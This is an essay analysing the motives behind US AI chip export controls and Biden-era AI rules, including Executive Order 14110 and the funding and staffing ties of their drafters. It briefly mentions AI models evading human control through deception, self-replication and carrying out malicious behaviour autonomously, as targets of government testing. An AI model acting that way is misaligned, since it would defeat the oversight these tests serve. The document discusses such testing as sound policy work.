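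Equipment controls also take a long time to affect chip production. A factory must install and adjust a new machine, then gradually reduce defects in its chips, so a machine that BIS blocked in December 2024 might not have produced useful AI chips for years. Someone who expected the decisive moment in AI by 2027 would have gained little by blocking it.

That argument has a limit, because anyone who wanted the chip ban to last ten years, for whatever reason, had to restrict the machines as well. If China cannot buy AI chips, it will try to make them, and BIS gave this as a reason for the equipment controls. The breadth of those controls is the feature that best fits rivalry. Fear of AI, whether in Chinese hands or beyond anyone's control, could explain restrictions on machines for making advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory, but it less easily explains restrictions on machines for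 making flash storage.

### Quotas and model weights

The AI Diffusion Framework required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions, according to the National Law Review. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* reports that 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, were exempt and that about 120 countries faced a cap. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could get none of these chips. Poland, a NATO ally, was among the capped countries.

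BIS set the caps in total processing performance. Most of the 120 countries each had an allocation of 790 million for 2025 to 2027, with ways for trusted companies to get more. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so each allocation equaled about 50,000 H100s. Unlike the earlier rules, this one limited the total computing power a country could buy, so chipmakers could not avoid it by redesigning their chips.

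The framework also controlled the weights of the most advanced "closed" models, meaning those trained with 10^26 operations or more whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Training one would take about 25,000 A100 chips a full year at 40 percent of their top speed. Executive Order 14110 had already used the same number to decide which American developers had to report to the government, so BIS took its limit from a rule on AI safety.

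The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* made it a "red flag" for a cloud computing company to train a model of this size for a customer headquartered in certain countries, meaning that the company should look into the customer before going ahead. The rule did not apply this red flag to an American developer training the same model for itself.

A China hawk could defend all this as a way to close the remaining routes to China: smuggled chips, rented computing power and stolen model weights. Someone worried about uncontrolled AI could defend it too, because it would give the government a rough record of where the world's computing power was and make it harder for a careless or malicious group to obtain a powerful model. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had suggested such a record in 2018.

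The security conditions could reflect either competition with China or concern about existential risk. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, which also records the later decision to rescind the framework, describes new requirements for storing advanced AI chips. A locked and guarded data centre keeps out Chinese spies and terrorists equally well. A condition that foreign companies test whether their models resist human control would have been much clearer evidence of concern about existential risk.

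The control on weights also left out "open" models, whose weights anyone can download. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a control on closed weights only. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so someone who feared dangerous AI in general might have wanted to control open models first. But export regulations generally do not apply to software that is already public, so the exemption may reflect the limits of BIS's powers more than its priorities.

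The size of the quotas is more informative. With 50,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed, a country could perform 10^26 operations in about two months, so the quota would not have stopped any of the 120 countries from training a model as large as those whose weights BIS had just decided to control. Leading developers would need far more chips by 2027, so the limit might have become tighter with time. But if officials had mainly wanted to keep dangerous training runs out of those countries, they would probably have set it much lower. The quota was better suited to keeping the largest data centres in the United States and its closest allies.

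## What the domestic AI texts show

The export rules bound American AI developers only in their dealings with foreigners. Four other texts set out what the Biden administration wanted from developers at home: the White House's overview of its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022), the July 2023 company commitments, Executive Order 14110, and the national security memorandum of October 2024. None contains the words "China", "extinction" or "existential", but they differ a good deal in what they cover.

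| Concern | Blueprint overview (5 principles) | Company commitments (8) | Executive Order 14110 (13 sections) | 2024 memorandum (8 sections) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 1 principle, and the stated aim of the whole | Parts of 3 | Section 7 | Much of subsection 4.2 |
| Workers | Jobs as one setting among several | Part of 1 | Section 6 | Mainly the government's own staff |
| Consumers | Parts of several | 2 | Section 8 | Hardly anything |
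| Privacy | 1 principle | Part of 1 | Section 9 | Parts of section 4 |
| Innovation | Background only | 1 | Section 5 | Subsection 3.1 |
| National security | None | Parts of 2 | Most of section 4 | Most of the text |
| Loss of control | None | 1 item in a list of 5 | 2 phrases | A few phrases in subsection 3.3 |
| "China" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Extinction" or "existential" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Word counts can understate the memorandum's focus on China. The word "competitors" appears six times, always meaning rival states, while some version of the list "human rights, civil rights, civil liberties" appears more than a dozen times. Yet CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* concludes that most of the memorandum is about outcompeting China. The White House probably left out China's name for diplomatic reasons, since any reader would have known which competitor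 it meant.

### A rights agenda older than ChatGPT

The White House science office announced the Blueprint project in October 2021, according to *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022) by EPIC, a privacy group. The office published the Blueprint on 4 October 2022, three days before the chip controls and eight weeks before ChatGPT. In *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology* (2022), Nelson, one of the office's deputy directors, spoke of parents jailed after facial recognition misidentified them and patients denied an organ transplant by a biased algorithm.

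The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* lists five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, an explanation of automated decisions, and access to a human alternative. They apply to any automated system, however simple, that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services, so they would cover even a crude program that scores benefit claims.

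The Blueprint's section on safe systems calls for testing before deployment and says the outcome may be a decision not to deploy the system. Civil-rights officials were proposing this for hospital and hiring software, although people now associate the idea with the AI safety movement. So a demand for testing in a later text doesn't by itself indicate fear of extinction.

The Blueprint had no legal force. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights* (2022) complained that it had "no power over the large tech companies", and an advocate who welcomed it wanted no exceptions for policing or national security. A year later, Executive Order 14110 directed the White House budget office to require minimum safeguards for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, and listed the Blueprint as one source for those safeguards. The order exempted national security systems, which it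 left to the memorandum.

The memorandum and a companion framework set rules for the military and intelligence agencies. They ban some uses of AI and require safeguards for "high-impact" ones. But CSIS reports that an agency's chief AI officer may waive those safeguards if they would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power and must review every waiver each year. Officials evidently took civil rights seriously enough to write them into military policy, but they let agencies put operations first in some cases.

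### What fills the 2023 order

Executive Order 14110 runs to about 35 pages in the Federal Register. Section 4, on safety and security, is the longest at about eight and a half pages. The sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy together take up about eight. The sections on innovation and the government's own use of AI take up about five each.

Many of the provisions have no plausible connection to China or to runaway AI. Biden told the labour secretary to remind employers that they must pay workers monitored by AI for all the hours they work. He asked for guidance on software that screens tenants, and for a report on AI in sentencing, parole and prison management. Section 5 covers visas for AI specialists, patents on inventions made with AI, and help for small businesses. Even section 4 covers faked images, child sexual abuse material and the screening of orders for synthetic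 DNA.

Two phrases reflect concern about losing control of AI. One is in the definition of a dangerous model, and the other is in a requirement that companies report tests for "self-replication or propagation".

Page counts don't measure legal force, though. The sections on workers and civil rights mostly told agencies to write reports and guidance, or "encouraged" independent regulators to act, but Section 4 placed a new duty on the companies building the most advanced models. The difference partly reflects existing law. Guidance on tenant screening explains how to comply with the Fair Housing Act, which the government could already enforce, but no comparable statute covered frontier models. So even officials who cared equally about both problems would have needed a new rule only for the models.

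### The reporting rule

Biden based that rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. The order says that developers' reports would "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". As with the export rules, the statute influenced the wording, so the order's references to national defence are weak evidence of the drafters' motives.

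The rule covers "dual-use foundation models". These are models trained on broad data, generally without people labelling it, that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and are useful in many settings. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that they perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

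- making it substantially easier for people without expertise to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through "deception or obfuscation".

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to block those uses.

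This definition would be hard to apply to an untrained model. Until the Commerce Department could write more detailed conditions, the order therefore relied on quantities that a developer can calculate in advance. A company had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster also had to report it if its machines were in a single data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

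At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold for a model in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs are slower, and at 40 percent of top speed the same run takes about 29 days. A run for a biological model takes 1,000 seconds at full speed, or less than 17 minutes.

About 100,000 H100 chips can do 10^20 16-bit operations per second. The order doesn't specify a bit length, and an H100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast, so about 50,000 chips would be enough if 8-bit operations count.

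A company with 20,000 H100s would not have to report its cluster, but it could train a reportable model in about five months at 40 percent of top speed. The government learns about particular training runs through the model threshold, and through the cluster threshold it learns which companies could complete such a run within weeks, whatever their plans. Owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power, so ideas from compute governance had reached domestic policy as well as the export rules.

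For each model, developers had to report their training activities, who held the weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of safety tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, those results had to cover any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

A China hawk would want much of this, especially the details on protecting model weights from theft. The order also told Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Biden issued that instruction under emergency powers over foreign hacking. Self-replication could also interest an ordinary cybersecurity official, since computer worms have copied themselves across networks for decades.

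The clause about evading human control is harder to explain by rivalry with China or concern for civil rights. Somebody involved in the drafting probably worried about loss of control, or listened to people who did. But the clause made little difference to who had to report, because the compute thresholds determined that for the time being. Those companies would have reported almost the same information without the clause.

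The rule also didn't prohibit anything. A company could report alarming test results and release the model the next day. If fear of extinction had persuaded the president, he might at least have tried to claim the power to delay a release. Perhaps his lawyers doubted that he had that power without a new law, so the rule's weakness is only modest evidence about how afraid officials were.

### Tests before and after the order

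The White House had already asked companies to test for self-replication as part of the July 2023 commitments. Its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists self-replication as one of five areas for testing, alongside weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, and societal risks such as bias. Other commitments cover watermarks on AI-made images and sound, research on discrimination and privacy, and the use of AI against cancer and climate change.

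The commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then available. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* strongly supported them and singled out the tests for biological, cyber and self-replication risks. The Center works on catastrophic risks from AI, so its approval suggests that people with those concerns got something they wanted, but it doesn't establish that they wrote the text. The seven companies had to accept the wording, and some of their staff shared those concerns.

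In the October 2024 memorandum, the White House described dangerous autonomy in more detail. It gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The testers would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The last of these is close to the scenario that many people worried about extinction describe, in which an AI builds other dangerous AIs.

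Sullivan justified this safety work in terms that a China hawk could accept. In a speech quoted by CSIS, he argued that soldiers and spies are slow to adopt systems they don't trust, so assurances of safety "will actually enable us to move faster". The same day Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, said that keeping the lead in the most advanced models was vital to national security. Sullivan's argument justifies work on reliability better than it justifies testing whether a model can build other dangerous models. An army will not use a system that fails unpredictably, but the result of that test might be a reason to slow down. Someone who wanted the test for its own sake would still have found the argument about speed useful for persuading the Pentagon.

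### Civil rights, jobs and the shock of ChatGPT

The domestic record also fits a third explanation, which involves neither competition with China nor existential risk. Biden's White House was already working on discrimination, workers' rights and consumer protection, and officials extended that agenda to AI after ChatGPT made it an urgent political subject.

The Blueprint's early start and the balance of the 2023 order strongly support this view. The arrangements for carrying out the order also suggest that Biden was not concerned mainly with China or runaway AI. He put his deputy chief of staff for policy in charge of a new White House AI Council and named 28 other members. They included the national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but also the secretaries of labour, housing and agriculture and the director of the Gender Policy Council.

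ChatGPT's release helps explain the timing and the new attention to frontier models. The Blueprint overview doesn't mention these models, but all three later texts have special provisions for them. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) describes a surge of interest among lawmakers after ChatGPT's release, which may at first have caught technology companies off guard.

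People drew different lessons from ChatGPT's release. A teacher could worry about cheating, a union about jobs, a general about China, and an AI researcher about losing control of it. The release made the government more likely to act on AI in 2023, much as the crisis over Taiwan hastened the chip controls, but it can't explain why officials set the threshold at 10^26 operations or wrote a clause about deception.

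The third explanation therefore accounts best for the largest part of the order and least well for the part that imposed a new duty on frontier developers. The sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy would probably have been much the same even if nobody in government had feared loss of control. If nobody had cared about civil rights, a far shorter order might still have included a reporting rule. The third explanation explains almost nothing about the chip controls, since they protect no American worker or tenant.

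### Present harms against extinction

Many of the other people who wanted AI rules disliked effective altruists, which critics who accuse them of capturing domestic policy rarely mention. Arnold and Toner, both of CSET, call the two camps "doomers" and "ethicists". Doomers fear all-powerful AI that nobody can control, while ethicists are concerned with harms that AI already causes, such as mass surveillance and the miserable conditions of people who label training data.

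Some ethicists dismiss talk of extinction as hype, or as a trick by companies to distract from the harm their products do now. Many doomers think those harms are trivial compared with the disasters they expect. Politics adds to the hostility, because the ethicists share the causes of the American left, while many doomers have more in common with libertarians or national security hawks.

Ethicists and doomers disagree partly about how likely a catastrophe is and partly about which systems the government should watch. Suppose a state's small fraud-detection program wrongly cuts thousands of families off welfare. The Blueprint's protections cover that program because of what it does to people. The 2023 reporting rule does not, because training the program took far fewer operations than the rule's threshold of 10^26. A company that trains a model above that threshold must report it, even if the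 model is still in the laboratory and has not yet affected anyone's rights. An ethicist can reasonably complain that a threshold based on compute misses nearly all the harm that AI does today. A doomer can answer that a rule based on harm already done would come too late for a system that might escape control.

The two camps still share some interests. Arnold and Toner list policies that would suit both, including more technical experts in government, better measurements of what AI can do, independent audits, public records of accidents, and clear liability when AI causes harm. The order already called for rapid hiring of AI specialists, and it defined "red-teaming", the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, broadly enough to cover both discriminatory answers and unforeseen behaviour. The 2024 memorandum likewise directed the AI Safety Institute to consider discrimination and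 privacy, where appropriate, as well as weapons and autonomy.

An executive order made such a truce easy because Biden could give each camp its own provisions without asking either to vote for the other's. In Congress, where supporters of regulation needed a majority, dozens of AI bills had largely stalled by August 2024. Arnold and Toner partly blame the feud, though they also report that industry lobbyists had gained the advantage. One would expect a coalition to produce an order this broad, so its breadth is poor evidence that any one member was in charge.

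### Talking to China about AI

The 2023 order committed the administration to promoting AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". Two days after Biden signed it, an international summit on AI safety opened at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the United States and China both signed a declaration. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) says the declaration acknowledged that misuse or loss of control of AI could cause catastrophic harm. The two governments held their own talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

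Whether a government moved only by rivalry would have sought any of this depends on what rivalry means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting AI decide on nuclear launches would give a country faster reactions, a gain of 1 for it and a loss of 1 for its rival, but that both countries would lose 5 from the added risk of accidental war. The country that automates ends up with 1 − 5 = −4, and its rival with −1 − 5 = −6. A government that cares only about its position relative to its rival would automate, because it would end up 2 points ahead, but one that also wants its own people to survive would refuse and hope that its rival did too.

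Cold War rivals cooperated on nuclear safety. McGuire takes this kind of cooperation as his model, and Siddiqui and colleagues cite it too. The talks with China are therefore evidence against only an extreme version of the competition explanation, in which every Chinese loss is an American gain. A China hawk with an ordinary fear of nuclear war could have supported the talks.

They aren't strong evidence for the existential-risk explanation either. The nuclear agreement is about generals handing a decision to a machine, which would be reckless even if the machine never deceived anyone. The United States also gave up very little by agreeing to it. The framework issued with the October 2024 memorandum had already forbidden American agencies to take humans out of decisions about using nuclear weapons, and CSIS thinks the subject probably came up in Geneva.

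The Bletchley declaration addresses loss of control more directly. No American statute limited what the administration could say at Bletchley, and it signed a text that described catastrophic harm more plainly than its domestic documents ever did. But signing required little of the administration, and China also signed.

Offering China a major concession, such as easing the chip controls in return for Chinese limits on the most dangerous systems, would have been a better test of US priorities. Someone who feared extinction above all might have considered this a good trade if China's compliance could be checked, but the administration kept tightening the controls.

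## Who wrote the policies and who funded them

The small group that designed the chip controls was mostly separate from the people who ran domestic AI policy. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a handful of colleagues, including Chhabra, Khan and McGuire, arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power was important. Jason Matheny joined them. He was the founding director of CSET, where Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan had also worked. CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy's money.

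Critics often argue straight from that connection to a motive. What these officials had said before they took office is better evidence.

### The designers of the chip controls

Matheny is clearly concerned about human extinction. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), he argued that preventing even a very unlikely catastrophe could be very valuable, because every future human life depends on preventing it. He illustrated this longtermist reasoning by estimating the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid impacts.

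Matheny (2017) told an audience of effective altruists how he had ended up in government. He had worked on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV until 2002, when scientists first built a virus from scratch and he began to worry about engineered diseases. That led him to the Future of Humanity Institute. He decided that people like Nick Bostrom were better researchers than he was, so he joined IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funding body, to get those researchers more money. He wanted IARPA to study risks including AI accidents. He urged his listeners to follow him into government, arguing that a 10 percent chance of influencing a $10 billion decision is worth $1 billion in expectation.

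Matheny's talk is clear evidence that he held this belief and planned to act on it in government. But he did not mention chips or China in the talk, and he spent much more of it on diseases and weapons than on AI. He left the White House in June 2022, four months before the chip controls came out, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

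Chhabra wrote mainly about China. In *The China challenge, democracy, and U.S. grand strategy* (2019), he argued that China might threaten democracy more than the Soviet Union had, partly because AI and mass surveillance could help dictators close off the road to freedom "for good". In an interview that October, published in the Center on National Security's *The Challenge of China* (2019), he spoke of technology that would allow "something like the perfection of dictatorship". Longtermists also fear permanent dictatorship, but Chhabra's concern came from Xinjiang and the political science of autocracy. In the same interview, he complained about factory jobs lost to China and said the United States should talk to China about AI safety.

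He did not want to cut China off from everything. He thought America benefited when Chinese developers depended on American software, such as Google's machine learning platform TensorFlow. In February 2020 he and four others co-wrote the CSET report *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020). WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* quotes the report's advice that the United States and its allies "coordinate on the terms" for exporting the best AI chips to China.

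Khan's early position was also narrower than the later policy. In April 2020 he and a co-author proposed controls on chipmaking equipment, so that China would stay "reliant on democracies for state-of-the-art chips". That implies selling China the chips but not the machines that make them. His 2021 testimony warned about "races to the bottom", which is the closest he came to the concerns of AI safety researchers.

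Buchanan studied hacking and statecraft and published a book on cybersecurity in 2017. He says he took up AI around 2015 because he found it intriguing and thought it would matter more than cyber operations. According to WIRED, he warned in his 2020 article on computing power that the United States was running out of time to limit China's access to it. McGuire came from the State Department and the congressional commission on AI, and WIRED does not count him among the CSET alumni.

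Of the five, only Matheny has a clear record of worrying about human extinction before 2021. For Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan, the evidence is mostly where they worked.

### How the plan became a rule

WIRED, which interviewed more than ten former officials and experts, reports that the team started with chipmaking equipment during the transition, following Khan's idea of keeping China dependent. During 2021, some of the team decided that dependence was not enough, because Chinese companies could still buy the best American chips. They set out to persuade the rest of the government to cut off the chips as well.

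Sullivan could have stopped them at this stage, but according to Buchanan he gave them "a lot of rope" while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine occupied most of the White House. The team also had to work out what might go wrong. China might punish Apple or stop selling critical minerals, and foreign companies might build a supply chain that avoided American parts.

Alan Estevez took over the Bureau of Industry and Security in the spring of 2022, after Raimondo, the commerce secretary, recruited him by appealing to his sense of service. Soon after he started, Chhabra and Matheny told him they were planning something big and needed his help. Senior officials had already approved the strategy, so the remaining dispute was mostly about scope. The White House wanted to restrict more items, while Commerce, whose job includes promoting growth, wanted a more tailored rule. Estevez told WIRED that "Tarun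 and I argued all the time," but said they never disagreed about the direction.

Raimondo's department issued the rule even though she had deeper doubts. Towards the end of Biden's term, she told The Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand", and she described export controls as speed bumps.

| Who had to agree | What they could do | What they gave as a reason or wanted |
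|---|---|---|
| Sullivan | Stop the plan before it reached the president | The largest possible lead in a few technologies |
| Estevez | Resist it in the bureau that wrote the rule | A weaker Chinese military |
| Raimondo | Object as head of the department issuing it | Narrower limits |
| Treasury officials | Object in meetings between agencies | Keeping China dependent on American technology |
| Biden | Refuse | Not giving China technology that could endanger American lives |
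| Japan and the Netherlands | Sell China the equipment that Americans could not | A share in a technology they believed was the future |

Estevez is the most useful case in the table because he ran the bureau that wrote the rule and didn't need to believe in AGI to support it. After more than three decades at the Pentagon, he knew that military planners would rather face an opponent with worse technology, whether or not AI was near a turning point. He made much the same case to Dutch and Japanese officials. He told WIRED his pitch was that the future belonged to AI. The officials didn't agree at first, and the United States announced the controls alone. Both countries agreed to parallel controls on equipment in January 2023.

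The drafters did not get everything they wanted. Buchanan calls his own view "maximalist". He says a more aggressive option would have been to use the foreign direct product rule to impose a near-total ban on chipmaking equipment for China, without negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese. He would also have restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier. The unconstrained clique that Davis imagines would probably have done both in 2022.

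Still, the drafters mattered a good deal. Several former officials credited Chhabra's determination and bureaucratic skill for getting the rule through. On its own, Commerce would probably have written a narrower rule, and the commission on AI had proposed only paperwork for AI chips. The small White House team may well have been necessary for the ban on chips. But its members had to win over people who gave military and commercial reasons for agreeing, and nobody in the table gave extinction as a reason.

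### The people behind the domestic rules

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who chaired the White House AI Council, had advised Democratic politicians on domestic policy since the Clinton years. Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office from October 2022, had earlier led the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to Biden, worked on the parts of Executive Order 14110 that dealt with competition, privacy, workers and consumers, and became the AI Safety Institute's first director in February 2024. These careers are fairly ordinary for senior officials in a Democratic administration. They give no particular reason to suspect that the three feared AI would cause human extinction, though they can't rule it out.

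Reed told the Associated Press in October 2023 that AI had both impressed and alarmed Biden, and described the president's reaction to faked pictures and cloned voices. The two men had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI, and Reed said it gave Biden more to worry about. Biden had therefore encountered the idea of losing control of AI in some form, but the film is unlikely to explain a hundred or so federal actions. Fraud and fakery were the more immediate worries in Reed's account.

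Raimondo was involved in both policies. She wanted narrower chip controls, and her department also ran the reporting rule and housed the AI Safety Institute. Her record looks more like that of a commerce secretary who looked after American business and carried out the president's decisions than that of a China hawk, who would have supported the chip controls more strongly.

Paul Christiano is the only one of these five officials well known for fearing an AI catastrophe. He had led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. He joined the government too late to write the order, but his ideas may already have reached the White House. In early 2023 the research centre he founded tested whether GPT-4, then unreleased, could copy itself and acquire resources. A few months later the White House put self-replication on its list of things companies should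 test for.

Buchanan is the main personal link between the chip controls and the domestic rules. He later took a role with the chief of staff's office. He says the administration hired probably more than a thousand people for AI work across many agencies in 2023 and 2024.

The most direct evidence of outside influence on the order concerns RAND, a research organisation that Matheny has run since 2022 and that has long-standing ties to the Pentagon. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, from late 2023, reports that RAND received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity, and had "played a crucial role" in drafting the order. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about this in September 2024. His letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cites an earlier Politico report that RAND staff gave the White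 House substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4. That section contains the reporting rule, which asks companies for the results of tests for self-replication. The clause about evading human control is in section 3, with the order's definitions.

RAND said it contributed initial recommendations for some provisions of the order, and it told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting it. But the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes him telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". The two statements can both be true if his staff did the work.

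Cruz also pointed out that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order. If RAND was already sending drafts to the White House, Alstott may have been describing ideas they had developed together, so the match cannot show who persuaded whom.

This is still the strongest link between Open Philanthropy's money and a policy text that covers loss of control. It does not show what RAND's drafters feared, because section 4 also covers weapons, hacking and the theft of model weights, which a defence research organisation would want to address anyway.

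### Open Philanthropy's grants

Explaining its 2019 support for CSET on its page *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy wrote that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority. It thought "single-minded pursuit" of superiority could make accidents and arms races much more dangerous, so its reasons do not sound like a plan to beat China. It also worried that CSET, by drawing attention to AI, could bring on regulation that might be premature.

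The donor's stated views do not appear to have set CSET's line. The donor opposed seeking the largest possible lead and hurrying to regulate, but several CSET staff went on to help the government seek such a lead, and Buchanan also worked on regulating quickly. The donor could have changed its mind, and it kept funding CSET after the centre's researchers had called for chip controls.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | What was happening |
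|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million over five years | CSET opens, four months before Trump puts Huawei on the Entity List |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | Biden takes office |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.92 million over three years | Senior officials have approved the chip strategy that summer |
| 2023 | RAND | About $16 million, by Cruz's figure | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 in October |

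The three grants to CSET add up to $101.9 million. The Washington Examiner reports $97 million for 2019 to 2021, and the difference may come from counting payments instead of commitments. About 38 percent of the $101.9 million came in August 2021, so that part cannot have paid for the papers of 2020. Open Philanthropy had written in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left CSET, and it gave the August 2021 grant about five months after he left, when he was already at the White House.

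CSET's founding staff came from different backgrounds. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology in its open-source branch, so his interest in China predated Open Philanthropy's funding. Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber operations at the Pentagon, and James Baker had been a military appeals judge. Helen Toner had closer ties to Open Philanthropy, where she had worked before studying Chinese AI in Beijing for an Oxford centre. Open Philanthropy expected the whole team to give "safety-conscious" advice, so they probably took AI accidents more seriously than most people in Washington did.

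### Borrowed staff and paid fellows

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofits. In outline:

1. The agency and the person's employer sign a written agreement about the job.
2. The person works at the agency for a limited time, usually up to two years, and can then go back.
3. The agency and the employer settle who pays. The employer often keeps paying the salary, and the agency may refund all of it, some of it or nothing.

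The refund determines who pays for the official. Suppose a researcher earns $150,000 a year. If the agency refunds the full salary, taxpayers have in effect hired a temporary official. If it refunds nothing, the employer or its donors have given the government $150,000 worth of staff. Agencies do not have to report these arrangements to the federal personnel office, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many there are.

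In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published details from hiring records it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny had hired Buchanan from CSET and asked him to help craft AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month. So taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work at the White House, although Open Philanthropy had funded CSET.

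The newspaper also suggested a commercial motive. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in early 2021, and Anthropic later supported chip controls. This charge is weak because Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration in favour of the controls in 2025, while Buchanan had made his argument about computing power in 2020, before the company existed.

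Buchanan replied that he had followed the law and government ethics requirements, and that he took orders only from Biden and his senior aides. He said he had worked throughout his career to ensure that the United States, not China, led the world in AI and that the technology was safe. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. His description of his career combines the two motives, as the combined explanation would predict, but he was answering an accusation. Matheny, who did fear extinction, brought in a colleague from the centre he had founded. The hire is better evidence of how the network reached the White House than of why its members wanted the controls.

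The fellowships are a separate case because a nonprofit pays for them. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in Politico on 13 October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It described a network pushing Washington to concentrate on long-term risks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that ran the programme, had received $2.9 million in start-up funding from Open Philanthropy, and two of Horizon's leaders had worked at CSET. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), all three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation had a fellow, and other fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments.

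These fellows started too late to have influenced the October 2022 controls. Open Philanthropy placed its first class of 15 that summer, after Biden had approved the chip package. Ten went to think tanks, two to Congress, and three to the executive branch, where they worked at the cybersecurity agency, a Pentagon policy office and the health department. One of the two in Congress had come from Nvidia. Another fellow, who had studied algorithmic fairness, joined a civil liberties group's project on equity in civic technology.

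Fellows may have mattered more to later policy. The Washington Examiner reported in 2025 that one fellow placed at the Bureau of Industry and Security had studied whether export controls could reduce "converged AI and bio risks". In December 2024 the bureau cited the danger of AI helping amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, which it had not raised in 2022. The article gives no dates for the fellow's work, so it is only a guess that the work influenced the bureau.

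Many of the fellows worked in Congress, which passed no major AI safety law. They may have shaped bills that never passed, but fellows in Congress are a poor explanation for an order written in the White House. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that host offices decide what fellows work on. By 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI.

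Cruz made his own accusation in July 2024, in letters to four agencies. In his letter to Raimondo, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he asked how agencies could have met the order's deadlines after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs. He listed four ways: hiring more staff, pausing other projects, giving existing employees extra duties, or borrowing fellows from outside. He then said the answer "may be" the last. The committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, cut the first three options, so agencies appeared to have had no choice but to bring in outsiders. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) repeated the shortened version.

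The complete sentence is much weaker evidence. The Commerce Department has thousands of employees, and moving some of them to AI work would be an ordinary response to a presidential order.

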